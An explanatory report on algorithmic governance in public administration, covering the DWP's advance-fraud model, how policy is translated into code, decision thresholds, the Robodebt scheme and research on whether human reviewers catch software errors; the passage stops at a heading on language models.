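# Algorithmic governance in human-computer collaboration: who sets the rules when software and people share decisions

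## What is algorithmic governance, and how do people and software share a decision?

Algorithmic governance is the use of rules carried out by software, alone or together with people, to regulate people's conduct or entitlements. Examples include a welfare agency using a risk score to choose which claims to check, a delivery company using an app to assign the next job, and a website filtering its users' posts. An algorithm here is a coded procedure that turns input data into an output such as a score or a ranking. Often a person is still involved, such as an official who signs the agency's letter or a volunteer who reviews a deleted post. When the outcome depends on both a software output and a human judgement, the software and the person share the decision, and somebody has written rules for both of their parts.

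### One request for an advance

People in Britain who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP's transparency record for the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, is detailed enough to trace a request from start to finish and identify where someone chose a rule.

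DWP also runs data-matching systems, as the barristers' magazine Counsel notes. These compare what a claimant has declared with records held elsewhere, so the first check on a claim may not involve prediction. Somebody chose which records to compare and how large a mismatch has to be before staff look into it.

The request for the advance then goes to the model, which takes in live claim data and returns a probability of fraud. DWP chose which characteristics of a claim the model uses. It also chose the outcomes of earlier advances as the prediction target, so past verdicts determine what the model detects. Requests that score above a threshold go to a member of staff. A lower threshold catches more fraud but makes more honest claimants wait. The record does not state the threshold, and DWP withholds the model's architecture, training data and scale of use under the law-enforcement exemption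 in the Freedom of Information Act.

A DWP employee reviews each referred request and approves or declines it. Unusually, the department mixes the high-risk requests with a random control group, leaves the risk rating out of the referral, and does not tell the employee that a model produced it. The control group also lets DWP test the model, which by its measure is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. A claimant whose request is declined can ask again, and the underlying benefit claim continues separately. DWP states that claimants can appeal payment decisions "as standard", with no distinct process for the model. The record names no body that would hear such an appeal, and the employee who declined the request could not tell the claimant whether a model had selected it.

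Other rules govern the model as a whole. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, compared groups of claimants by relative likelihood, the rate for one group divided by the rate for the largest group. If the model flagged 6% of one group and 4% of the largest, the relative likelihood would be 1.5. DWP treats anything outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. It calculated the ratio twice, once for how often the model flags a group's requests and once for how often staff then refuse the flagged ones. DWP called the result "good" where the two ratios moved together.

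The model passed this test for claimants under 35, because it flagged them more often and staff also refused them more often. It failed for non-UK nationals, whom it flagged more often but staff refused at the same rate as UK nationals. The results were worse still for older claimants, who had more referrals and a lower share of correct ones. DWP kept the model running and undertook to retrain it. If DWP had defined a good outcome as an equal chance of referral for every group, which it describes as the traditional test, the model would have failed for younger claimants too. The test also counts a referral as correct whenever staff refused the request, so any mistakes by staff affect the measure of the software.

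### What the term covers

In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) present the concept as the idea that digital technologies produce social order in a specific way. They trace it through public administration, the management of labour and online communication. They conclude from short case studies of predictive policing and automated content moderation that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested", in that it differs between jurisdictions and is shaped by interests, power and resistance. The advance request is a small example, since another ministry could run the same model with a different threshold and govern its claimants differently.

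Algorithmic governance has no common definition, as Gritsenko and Wood (2022) point out in *Algorithmic governance*, and the proposed definitions differ partly on whether the influence must be intentional. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) reserve that term for sustained, intentional attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk by algorithmic decision-making. A broader definition, which Gritsenko and Wood quote from the communication scholars Latzer and Festic, also includes unintentional steering. If a search engine's ranking pushes a local newspaper out of sight and nobody planned it, that is governance only under the broader definition. The broader definition seems more useful for studying who sets the rules, because a rule that nobody meant to make still has an owner who could change it.

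*Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (Latzer and Just, 2020) distinguishes governance *by* algorithms from governance *of* algorithms. Governance by algorithms is the steering that software does, with its effects on individuals and society. Governance of algorithms is what people do to control the software, through law, risk assessment, ethical codes or general principles such as transparency. The referral of a risky request is an example of governance by algorithms, and the fairness assessment is an example of governance of algorithms. The two affect each other, since a decision to retrain the model changes whom it flags next year.

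The sociologist A. Aneesh called governance by software "algocracy". *Global Labor* (2009) examined workers based in India who worked online on projects for corporations in the United States. No manager had direct bureaucratic control across that distance, and Aneesh argued that software held the work together, because its programming organised the workers' tasks through data servers. On this account, a bureaucracy governs through legal-rational rules, a market through prices, and an algocracy through code. An earlier paper, *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, compared algocracy with bureaucracy and, instead of the market, "panoptic" organisation, which governs through surveillance.

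In a passage that Gritsenko and Wood quote, Aneesh argued that algocracy is distinct from bureaucracy on a computer because legal code and binary code share no common language. A worker can misread, bend or refuse an office rule, but a program may offer only the permitted option. Gritsenko and Wood describe this as power exercised in advance, through the design of the choices. They compared the governance of speeding, disinformation and the sharing economy, and argue that algorithms raise efficiency but leave the people who govern less discretion.

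Three illustrative cases cannot establish a general law, and the advance request fits only in part. The DWP employee keeps full discretion over the requests that arrive but has lost any say in which ones do.

In a talk published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" in the stronger sense of "rule by algorithm". Elsewhere, he builds an argument about legitimacy on that sense. One can also use the word as a plain description without accepting his argument.

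### Eight types of rule by software

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, proposed a finer classification in 2018. It builds on an older idea from the study of regulation, described in *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018), that any system of control has three components, which set a standard, gather information and modify behaviour. Yeung allowed two settings for each component. The standard is either fixed or adaptive, changing as the system runs. Monitoring either reacts to violations that existing data reveal or predicts conduct that has not yet come to light. Enforcement is either automatic or advisory, in which case the software recommends and a person acts. These settings combine to give eight types, which the table pairs with everyday examples.

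| Standard | Monitoring | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Reactive | Automatic | A speed camera that triggers a fine |
| Fixed | Reactive | Advisory | A data match that alerts a benefits officer |
| Fixed | Predictive | Automatic | A card payment that fails because its fraud score is above a set limit |
| Fixed | Predictive | Advisory | A risk score that sends a claim to a caseworker |
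| Adaptive | Reactive | Automatic | A camera that enforces a speed limit which changes with the traffic |
| Adaptive | Reactive | Advisory | A system that learns a firm's normal spending and alerts an auditor to departures |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Automatic | A spam filter that keeps learning and blocks messages before delivery |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Advisory | A navigation app that forecasts congestion and suggests a route |

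The referred advance request belongs in the fourth row. "Fixed" is debatable, since DWP retrains the model, but staff order the retraining and the model does not revise itself in between. A data match on the same person's claim would fall in the second row. A request with a low score belongs in the third row, because it is paid without an employee's review if no other fraud control stops it. DWP insists that there is "no automated decision making by the model", yet the same record compares the waiting time for referred requests with that for requests "approved automatically". One benefit claim can therefore pass through three of the eight types, so no single type describes the whole system.

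### Five ways to share a decision

Yeung's last component has only two settings, and "advisory" is a broad one. A common alternative, from the study of automation, classifies systems by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot work without human input. With a human *on* the loop, it can, but a person may review and reverse the result. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody reviews or reverses the result. Danaher objects in the IEET talk that this classification treats a decision as a single step.

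Danaher splits the process into four steps, which are sensing (collecting data), processing, acting and learning. People can do each step themselves (1), share it with software (2), supervise software that does it (3) or leave it to software entirely (4), which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible arrangements. The advance request is roughly 4-4-2-2, because software collects and scores the data while people and software share the payment decisions and the retraining. Danaher acknowledges that "shared" is vague. Five arrangements differ enough in what the person sees and does to need separate names.

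**Software decides alone.** A mortgage website returns "accept" or "reject" and the lender acts on it. A person may be able to reverse the decision afterwards, but no one has to review it before it takes effect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets special rules for decisions of this kind.

**Software sorts cases.** In this arrangement, the software chooses which cases a person will examine, and the person decides those cases. The DWP model works this way. Wrongly flagged requests are much more likely to be discovered than fraudulent requests with low scores, because flagged requests go to an employee, while low-scoring ones reach an employee only if another control or the random sample picks them up.

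**Software recommends.** The official sees a score, ranking or proposed answer for a case, then formally decides. Because the official knows what the software proposed, they can knowingly override it, that is, make a decision that departs from its output. The DWP employee, who sees no rating, can approve or refuse a request but cannot knowingly disagree with the model. Latzer and Just argue that many internet services, including search engines and recommender systems, belong in this category because their designers meant them to augment human choices. They therefore consider the phrase "algorithmic decision-making" misleading.

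**Software can moderate a group** by choosing which comments appear first, summarising a discussion, or combining many votes into one result by an aggregation rule. Whoever programs the vote count has to pick one of many possible rules, as an example that Danaher takes from the philosopher Christian List shows. If two people vote on options A and B, there are four possible combinations of votes. A rule assigns A or B to each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, including "always A" and "always do what the first voter wants". With ten voters there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, although most of them are absurd.

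**Software sits as a member.** It votes or gives an opinion alongside people, and its influence depends on the aggregation rule. If a panel of one program and two people decides by majority, the program's vote affects the outcome only when the two people disagree, when it breaks the tie.

### Who answers

When a shared decision goes wrong, people ask for accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than everyday use, where the word often means little more than good conduct. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

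In Bovens's definition, the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, and they can come through another body, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because a published document may give a forum material it needs but does not by itself lead anyone in particular to scrutinize it. Consultation and participation also fall short, because they come before a decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct.

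By this test the transparency record is a precondition for accountability, and the accountability relation itself appears in DWP's dealings with oversight bodies. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised the model with the department, which replied in a letter that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. The National Audit Office drew attention to the over-referral of older claimants and non-UK nationals. IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, raised the fairness assessment with the department. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents and published its criticisms in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, but DWP does not have to justify itself to the group as it does to a committee of MPs.

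Arguments about "human control" tend to confuse accountability in this sense, meaning who answers to a forum afterwards, with two other matters. One is who oversees the software, with the power to question, override or stop it. The other is who sets the rules. For the advance request, Parliament and ministers set the terms of the benefit, while a DWP team called the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service owns the model that selects whom staff will check.

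The employee's review, which DWP calls the "ultimate safeguard", is a check on the individual request but not on the model. DWP sensibly hides the model's role from the employee, because a risk rating might sway the review. But an employee who does not know that a model is involved cannot notice if it keeps referring the wrong people. Only the analysts who compare referrals with outcomes can detect this, and they work for the department that is accountable for the results.

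## Who sets the rule when a policy is turned into code?

Several people work on a rule between the vote in parliament and its appearance on an official's screen, and each of them can change what it does. An invented example is a benefit that pays a higher rate to people who live alone. The table traces the phrase "live alone" from the statute to the screen.

| Step | The rule at this step | Who usually decides |
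|---|---|---|
| Statute | People who live alone get the higher rate | The legislature |
| Guidance | A guest who stays more than three nights a week counts as a resident | The agency's policy staff |
| Specification | Anyone who receives post at the address counts as a resident | Agency analysts and the vendor's engineers |
| Training data | A model learns from past cases in which investigators reported a hidden partner | The vendor's data scientists, using the agency's records |
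| Threshold | A score above 0.7 opens an investigation | An agency manager, or the vendor through a default setting |
| Screen design | The caseworker sees a red banner and must type a reason to close the case | The vendor's interface designers |

Suppose a claimant's adult son moved out last year but still has his bank statements sent to the old address. The claimant lives alone under the statute and the guidance, but not under the specification, so she loses the higher rate because an analyst needed a test that a computer could run. The legislature debated only the first row of the table. A system without machine learning has no training data, and often no threshold, but somebody still has to write the specification.

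### Discretion moves to the designers

Before computers, officials filled such gaps case by case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. He argued in 1980 that their daily decisions in effect become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how two Dutch agencies came to operate without them.

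The officials who awarded student grants used to know most of their applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A student who came to the office by car could lose the grant because the head of department reasoned that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s, they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.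 When students began to enter their own data, the clerks' jobs started to disappear as well. This left a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design the systems, manage production, or answer questions and complaints.

Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras recorded most violations and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines whatever the circumstances.

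Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term and which databases to link. In the student grant system, the designers coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. Courts can correct a misreading once a case reaches them, but Bovens and Zouridis saw the larger problem as political, because designers who write general rules are close to legislating. Their thesis is based on two agencies that handled very many cases under laws with an if-then structure, and they left open whether it extends to work such as teaching, nursing or policing.

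### Technological due process

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examines what this means for American administrative law. An agency must give a person notice and a hearing when it decides their case, and it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments when it makes a rule for many people. An automated benefits system does both jobs at once, and Citron argues that it follows neither set of safeguards. Programmers "routinely change the substance of rules" when they translate them into code, as happened in Colorado's public benefits system, and the public cannot comment on these changes because nobody announces them.

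Hearings do little to repair this. Hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right, and the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. An expert could explain the fault to the hearing officer, but under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the cost of any extra procedure against its benefit. If the expert costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $2,000, the claimant will not get the expert. But if the same line of code has cost 1,000 people $2,000 each, refusing the expert saves $50,000 and leaves a $2 million error in place.

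Automation may also affect which rules an agency adopts. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who reported that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. This is one person's report, but any agency that pays for its own software has an incentive to avoid such policies.

Citron calls the remedy technological due process. People would get meaningful notice, systems would keep audit trails, and hearing officers would have to explain in detail any reliance on an automated decision. Agencies would also look for errors themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) later objected more broadly that legislatures give agencies power for their expertise and ability to adapt quickly, so an agency that loses those qualities through automation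 weakens the case for its own authority.

### Buying a policy

The programmer often works for another organisation. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a 2023 statement by US Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that such purchases can make policy without any of the usual policymaking procedures. US law exempts government contracts from the public-comment requirement, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Purchasing rules focus on matters such as price and fair competition, so nobody involved has the job of examining the assumptions built into the product about the people it will be used to assess.

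In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture used a system that searched food stamp transactions for signs of fraud, and disqualified several grocery stores serving Muslim East African communities based on its output. The system flagged large purchases minutes apart, round dollar amounts and unusually big bills. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, so purchases came in quick succession. Families without transport made fewer and larger trips, customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound, and a family might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze. Whoever decided to use one model of normal shopping for every store made a policy decision, probably without noticing.

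Designers also choose what a model predicts. Nobody can observe every crime that a released prisoner commits, so risk tools predict re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. PredPol, which dozens of American police departments bought, adapted its model from seismology and treated crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Wisconsin's courts used a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing. When a defendant challenged it, the case reached the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the tool used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about the question.

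These examples of failure were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how often vendors' choices do harm. There is broader evidence that agencies do not know what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and details of its development.

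Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy. Agencies would give expert reasons for these choices, involve the public, and use software that shows its value-laden settings to the people who use it. The proposal focuses on choices that limit an agency's later discretion or favor one value over another, and does not call for a public hearing on every line of code. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* points out that local governments can acquire AI without a conventional tender, so even a reformed purchasing process would miss some systems.

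### Why a threshold is a value judgement

Of all these settings, the threshold is the easiest to mistake for a technical detail. Suppose a model gives each claim a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the agency flags the claim, it makes a false accusation with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of C_FP (for "false positive"). If it lets the claim through, it misses a fraud with probability *p*, at a cost of C_FN ("false negative"). Flagging has the lower expected cost when

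*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. A claim scored 0.5 triggers an investigation under the first threshold but not under the second.

The formula assumes that the score is a true probability, so that about a fifth of the claims scored 0.2 are fraudulent, and that correct decisions cause no loss. It also requires the losses from both kinds of error to be measured in the same unit. Data can help estimate how much money a missed fraud loses, but they cannot determine how much money equals an honest family's week without food. The two losses also fall on different people.

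The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the values that would justify a given threshold. Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%. Mulligan and Bamberger recount that when researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used that default, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. The errors disproportionately affected African-American and Latino members. Amazon's own guide recommended 99% or above for many police uses. A match score need not be a probability, but if it is read as one, a threshold of 0.80 makes sense when a false match is four times as bad as a missed one, and 0.99 when it is 99 times as bad. A police department that kept the default would have adopted the lower threshold without discussing it.

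The right threshold also depends on what happens after a case is flagged. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a flagged request for an advance goes to an employee, so a false positive delays an honest claimant and perhaps leads to a wrong refusal. If a flag created a debt without anyone checking it, a false positive would do much more harm, and the threshold should be higher.

### The case for code

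The behaviour of the Dutch grant officials is a reason to doubt that officials should have kept their discretion. A program does not check who has come by car, and it can reduce a girl's grant for her sewing only if someone writes that rule down, where others can object to it. Bovens and Zouridis make this argument, and they cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most of the errors came from cases that the system only partly covered, where officials relied on it too much.

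Code is also easier to inspect, at least in principle. An auditor can read a program and test it on invented claims before it processes real ones, which nobody can do with the habits of a thousand officials. An auditor learns less from reading the code of a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends on its training data, but can still test the model on invented cases.

I find consistency the weaker half of the argument, since a consistent program also repeats its mistakes. The other half, inspection, depends on someone publishing the rules or letting an outsider examine them. Bovens and Zouridis therefore proposed that agencies put their decision trees online and that parliaments or audit offices review how software translates the law. They also wanted customer panels to help refine the rules, and hardship clauses that let a person depart from the program when its result is patently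 unjust. Years later, the rigid recovery of childcare benefits became a national scandal in the Netherlands.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government raised debts using a different rule, in a scheme known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later reconstructed the scheme's history, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its overview.

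The Department of Human Services (DHS), which administered benefits, had for years compared the income recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office, and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. In 2015 the government set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. It expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure, and the savings depended on removing compliance officers from most cases.

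Under the new design, the tax office's figure became the main evidence and the recipient had to disprove it. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain the discrepancy, the system spread the reported income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It did the same for people who logged on and confirmed the annual figure, without warning them that it would.

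Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefit for the other 13, when they have no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented taper), the system calculates that each payment should have been (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 lower. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a debt of A$5,525 for a person who owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

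Disproving such a debt was hard. DHS asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during that phase.

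Some of Robodebt's faults were ordinary programming errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But senior officials knew what the averaging rule was and had legal advice against it, so averaging was not a case of a programmer quietly distorting a statute.

In November 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that DSS thought the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislative change. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation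 was required. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March, and parliament never voted on the averaging rule.

In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

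The Ombudsman's investigation was one of several chances to stop the scheme. In April 2017 he reported that the system's business rules accurately captured the law, and ministers cited him for the next two years. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. Citron had warned of a similar problem, in which hearings could correct a single result without changing the general rule. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised.

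Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. It settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration to the same effect. In July 2023 the Royal Commission found that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

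In May 2020 the government announced that it would undo the averaged debts by refunding A$746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off A$1.751 billion. All these debts relied on one rule, so one legal conclusion was enough to cancel them. The government settled a class action in November 2020. The New Daily (2023) put that settlement at A$1.2 billion, a figure that appears to overlap with the refunds and write-offs. In June 2026 a court approved a second settlement, the largest in an Australian class action. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, reports that this took the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion.

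In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from certain rules (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The aim was to stop tax and benefit income tests from reducing the compensation of about 125,000 people (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the class action had meanwhile gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

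Changing the budget process has been easier than legislating on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include the legal advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Under the framework, agencies would explain their systems in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had promised to consider both proposals. An opinion piece in The New Daily was still calling for the framework in April 2026.

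## Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Robodebt raised debts that no official had checked, so an obvious remedy is to make an official check them. Many governments have written such a requirement into their rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, manuals and court rulings on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, including all ten documents about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

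Green's main objection is that these policies rely on people to tell the software's good outputs from its bad ones, and Green concludes from a review of the research that people mostly cannot. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk tools, typically to detain someone the tool would have released.

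Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems easier to adopt. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm that sorts job seekers as objective. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service described it as a "second opinion" for staff to review. If the review fails, people tend to blame the reviewer. Better reviewers would not satisfy people who oppose a use altogether, such as police facial recognition, because police could still watch them with a more accurate system.

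The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose. His objection is too strong, because a score could change a few sentences a year without deciding any of them alone. But that requires judges to give the score limited weight, and Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople paid more attention to risk after seeing a score.

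### When a second look lowers accuracy

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to investigate a claim. Let *p* be the share of cases that the software gets right, *r* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Then

joint accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pw*.

With *p* = 0.90, *r* = 0.30 and *w* = 0.05, this gives 0.90 + 0.03 − 0.045 = 0.885. In 1,000 cases the software makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of them but wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct outputs, so the agency pays for a reviewer and ends up with 115 mistakes instead of 100.

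Review leaves overall accuracy unchanged when the reviewer's corrections equal the new mistakes, that is, when (1 − *p*)*r* = *pw*, or *r* = *pw*/(1 − *p*). In this example *r* would have to be 0.45. The table shows how quickly the required *r* rises with the software's accuracy.

| Software's accuracy (*p*) | Errors the reviewer must correct if *w* is 5% | Correct outputs the reviewer may spoil if *r* is 30% |
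|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | Impossible | 0.3% |

In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 30 of the 75 were right, so the overrides as a whole lowered accuracy.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, a reviewer who cancels many accusations can do good while lowering accuracy. The formula also requires a correct answer that everyone accepts, which is a large assumption in child protection or sentencing. And a joint accuracy of 88.5% might still be far better than the reviewer's accuracy alone. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, where people with software outperform people alone, from synergy, where the combination outperforms whichever of the two does better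 alone.

### The earlier experiments

Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they showed laypeople a risk score and asked them to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score for Black defendants than for white ones, and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reported a second set of experiments, on pretrial release and lending. Green later summarized that the software's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but that people typically chose wrongly when to depart from it, and that explanations did not help.

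Crowdworkers lack a judge's experience, and their decisions don't send anyone to jail. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got closer to real administration in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert.

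The second experiment, with 904 participants, found a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person they were judging, whether the advice came from software or from an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. If so, such alertness can reduce selective adherence, but one unreplicated result after a national scandal is weak evidence for a training programme.

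Kentucky has used a scoring system to assess defendants since 1976 and later added recommendations. According to the Minneapolis Fed, this let the economist Alex Albright separate the effect of a recommendation on working judges from the effect of a score. A recommendation may change what a judge stands to lose from a decision as well as what the judge believes about the defendant.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises Albright's finding that the racial gap in detention widened, partly because judges in whiter counties complied more and partly because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. A single statewide override rate would have hidden both patterns. The studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that pretrial tools reduced detention much less than supporters had expected, or not at all,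 and they attribute this largely to judges' uneven compliance.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

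The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the software's errors, while those judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

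This is awkward for oversight policies, because agencies usually buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. Green makes the same point using Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983), in which an organisation installs a machine because it outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to supervise it.

### With language models

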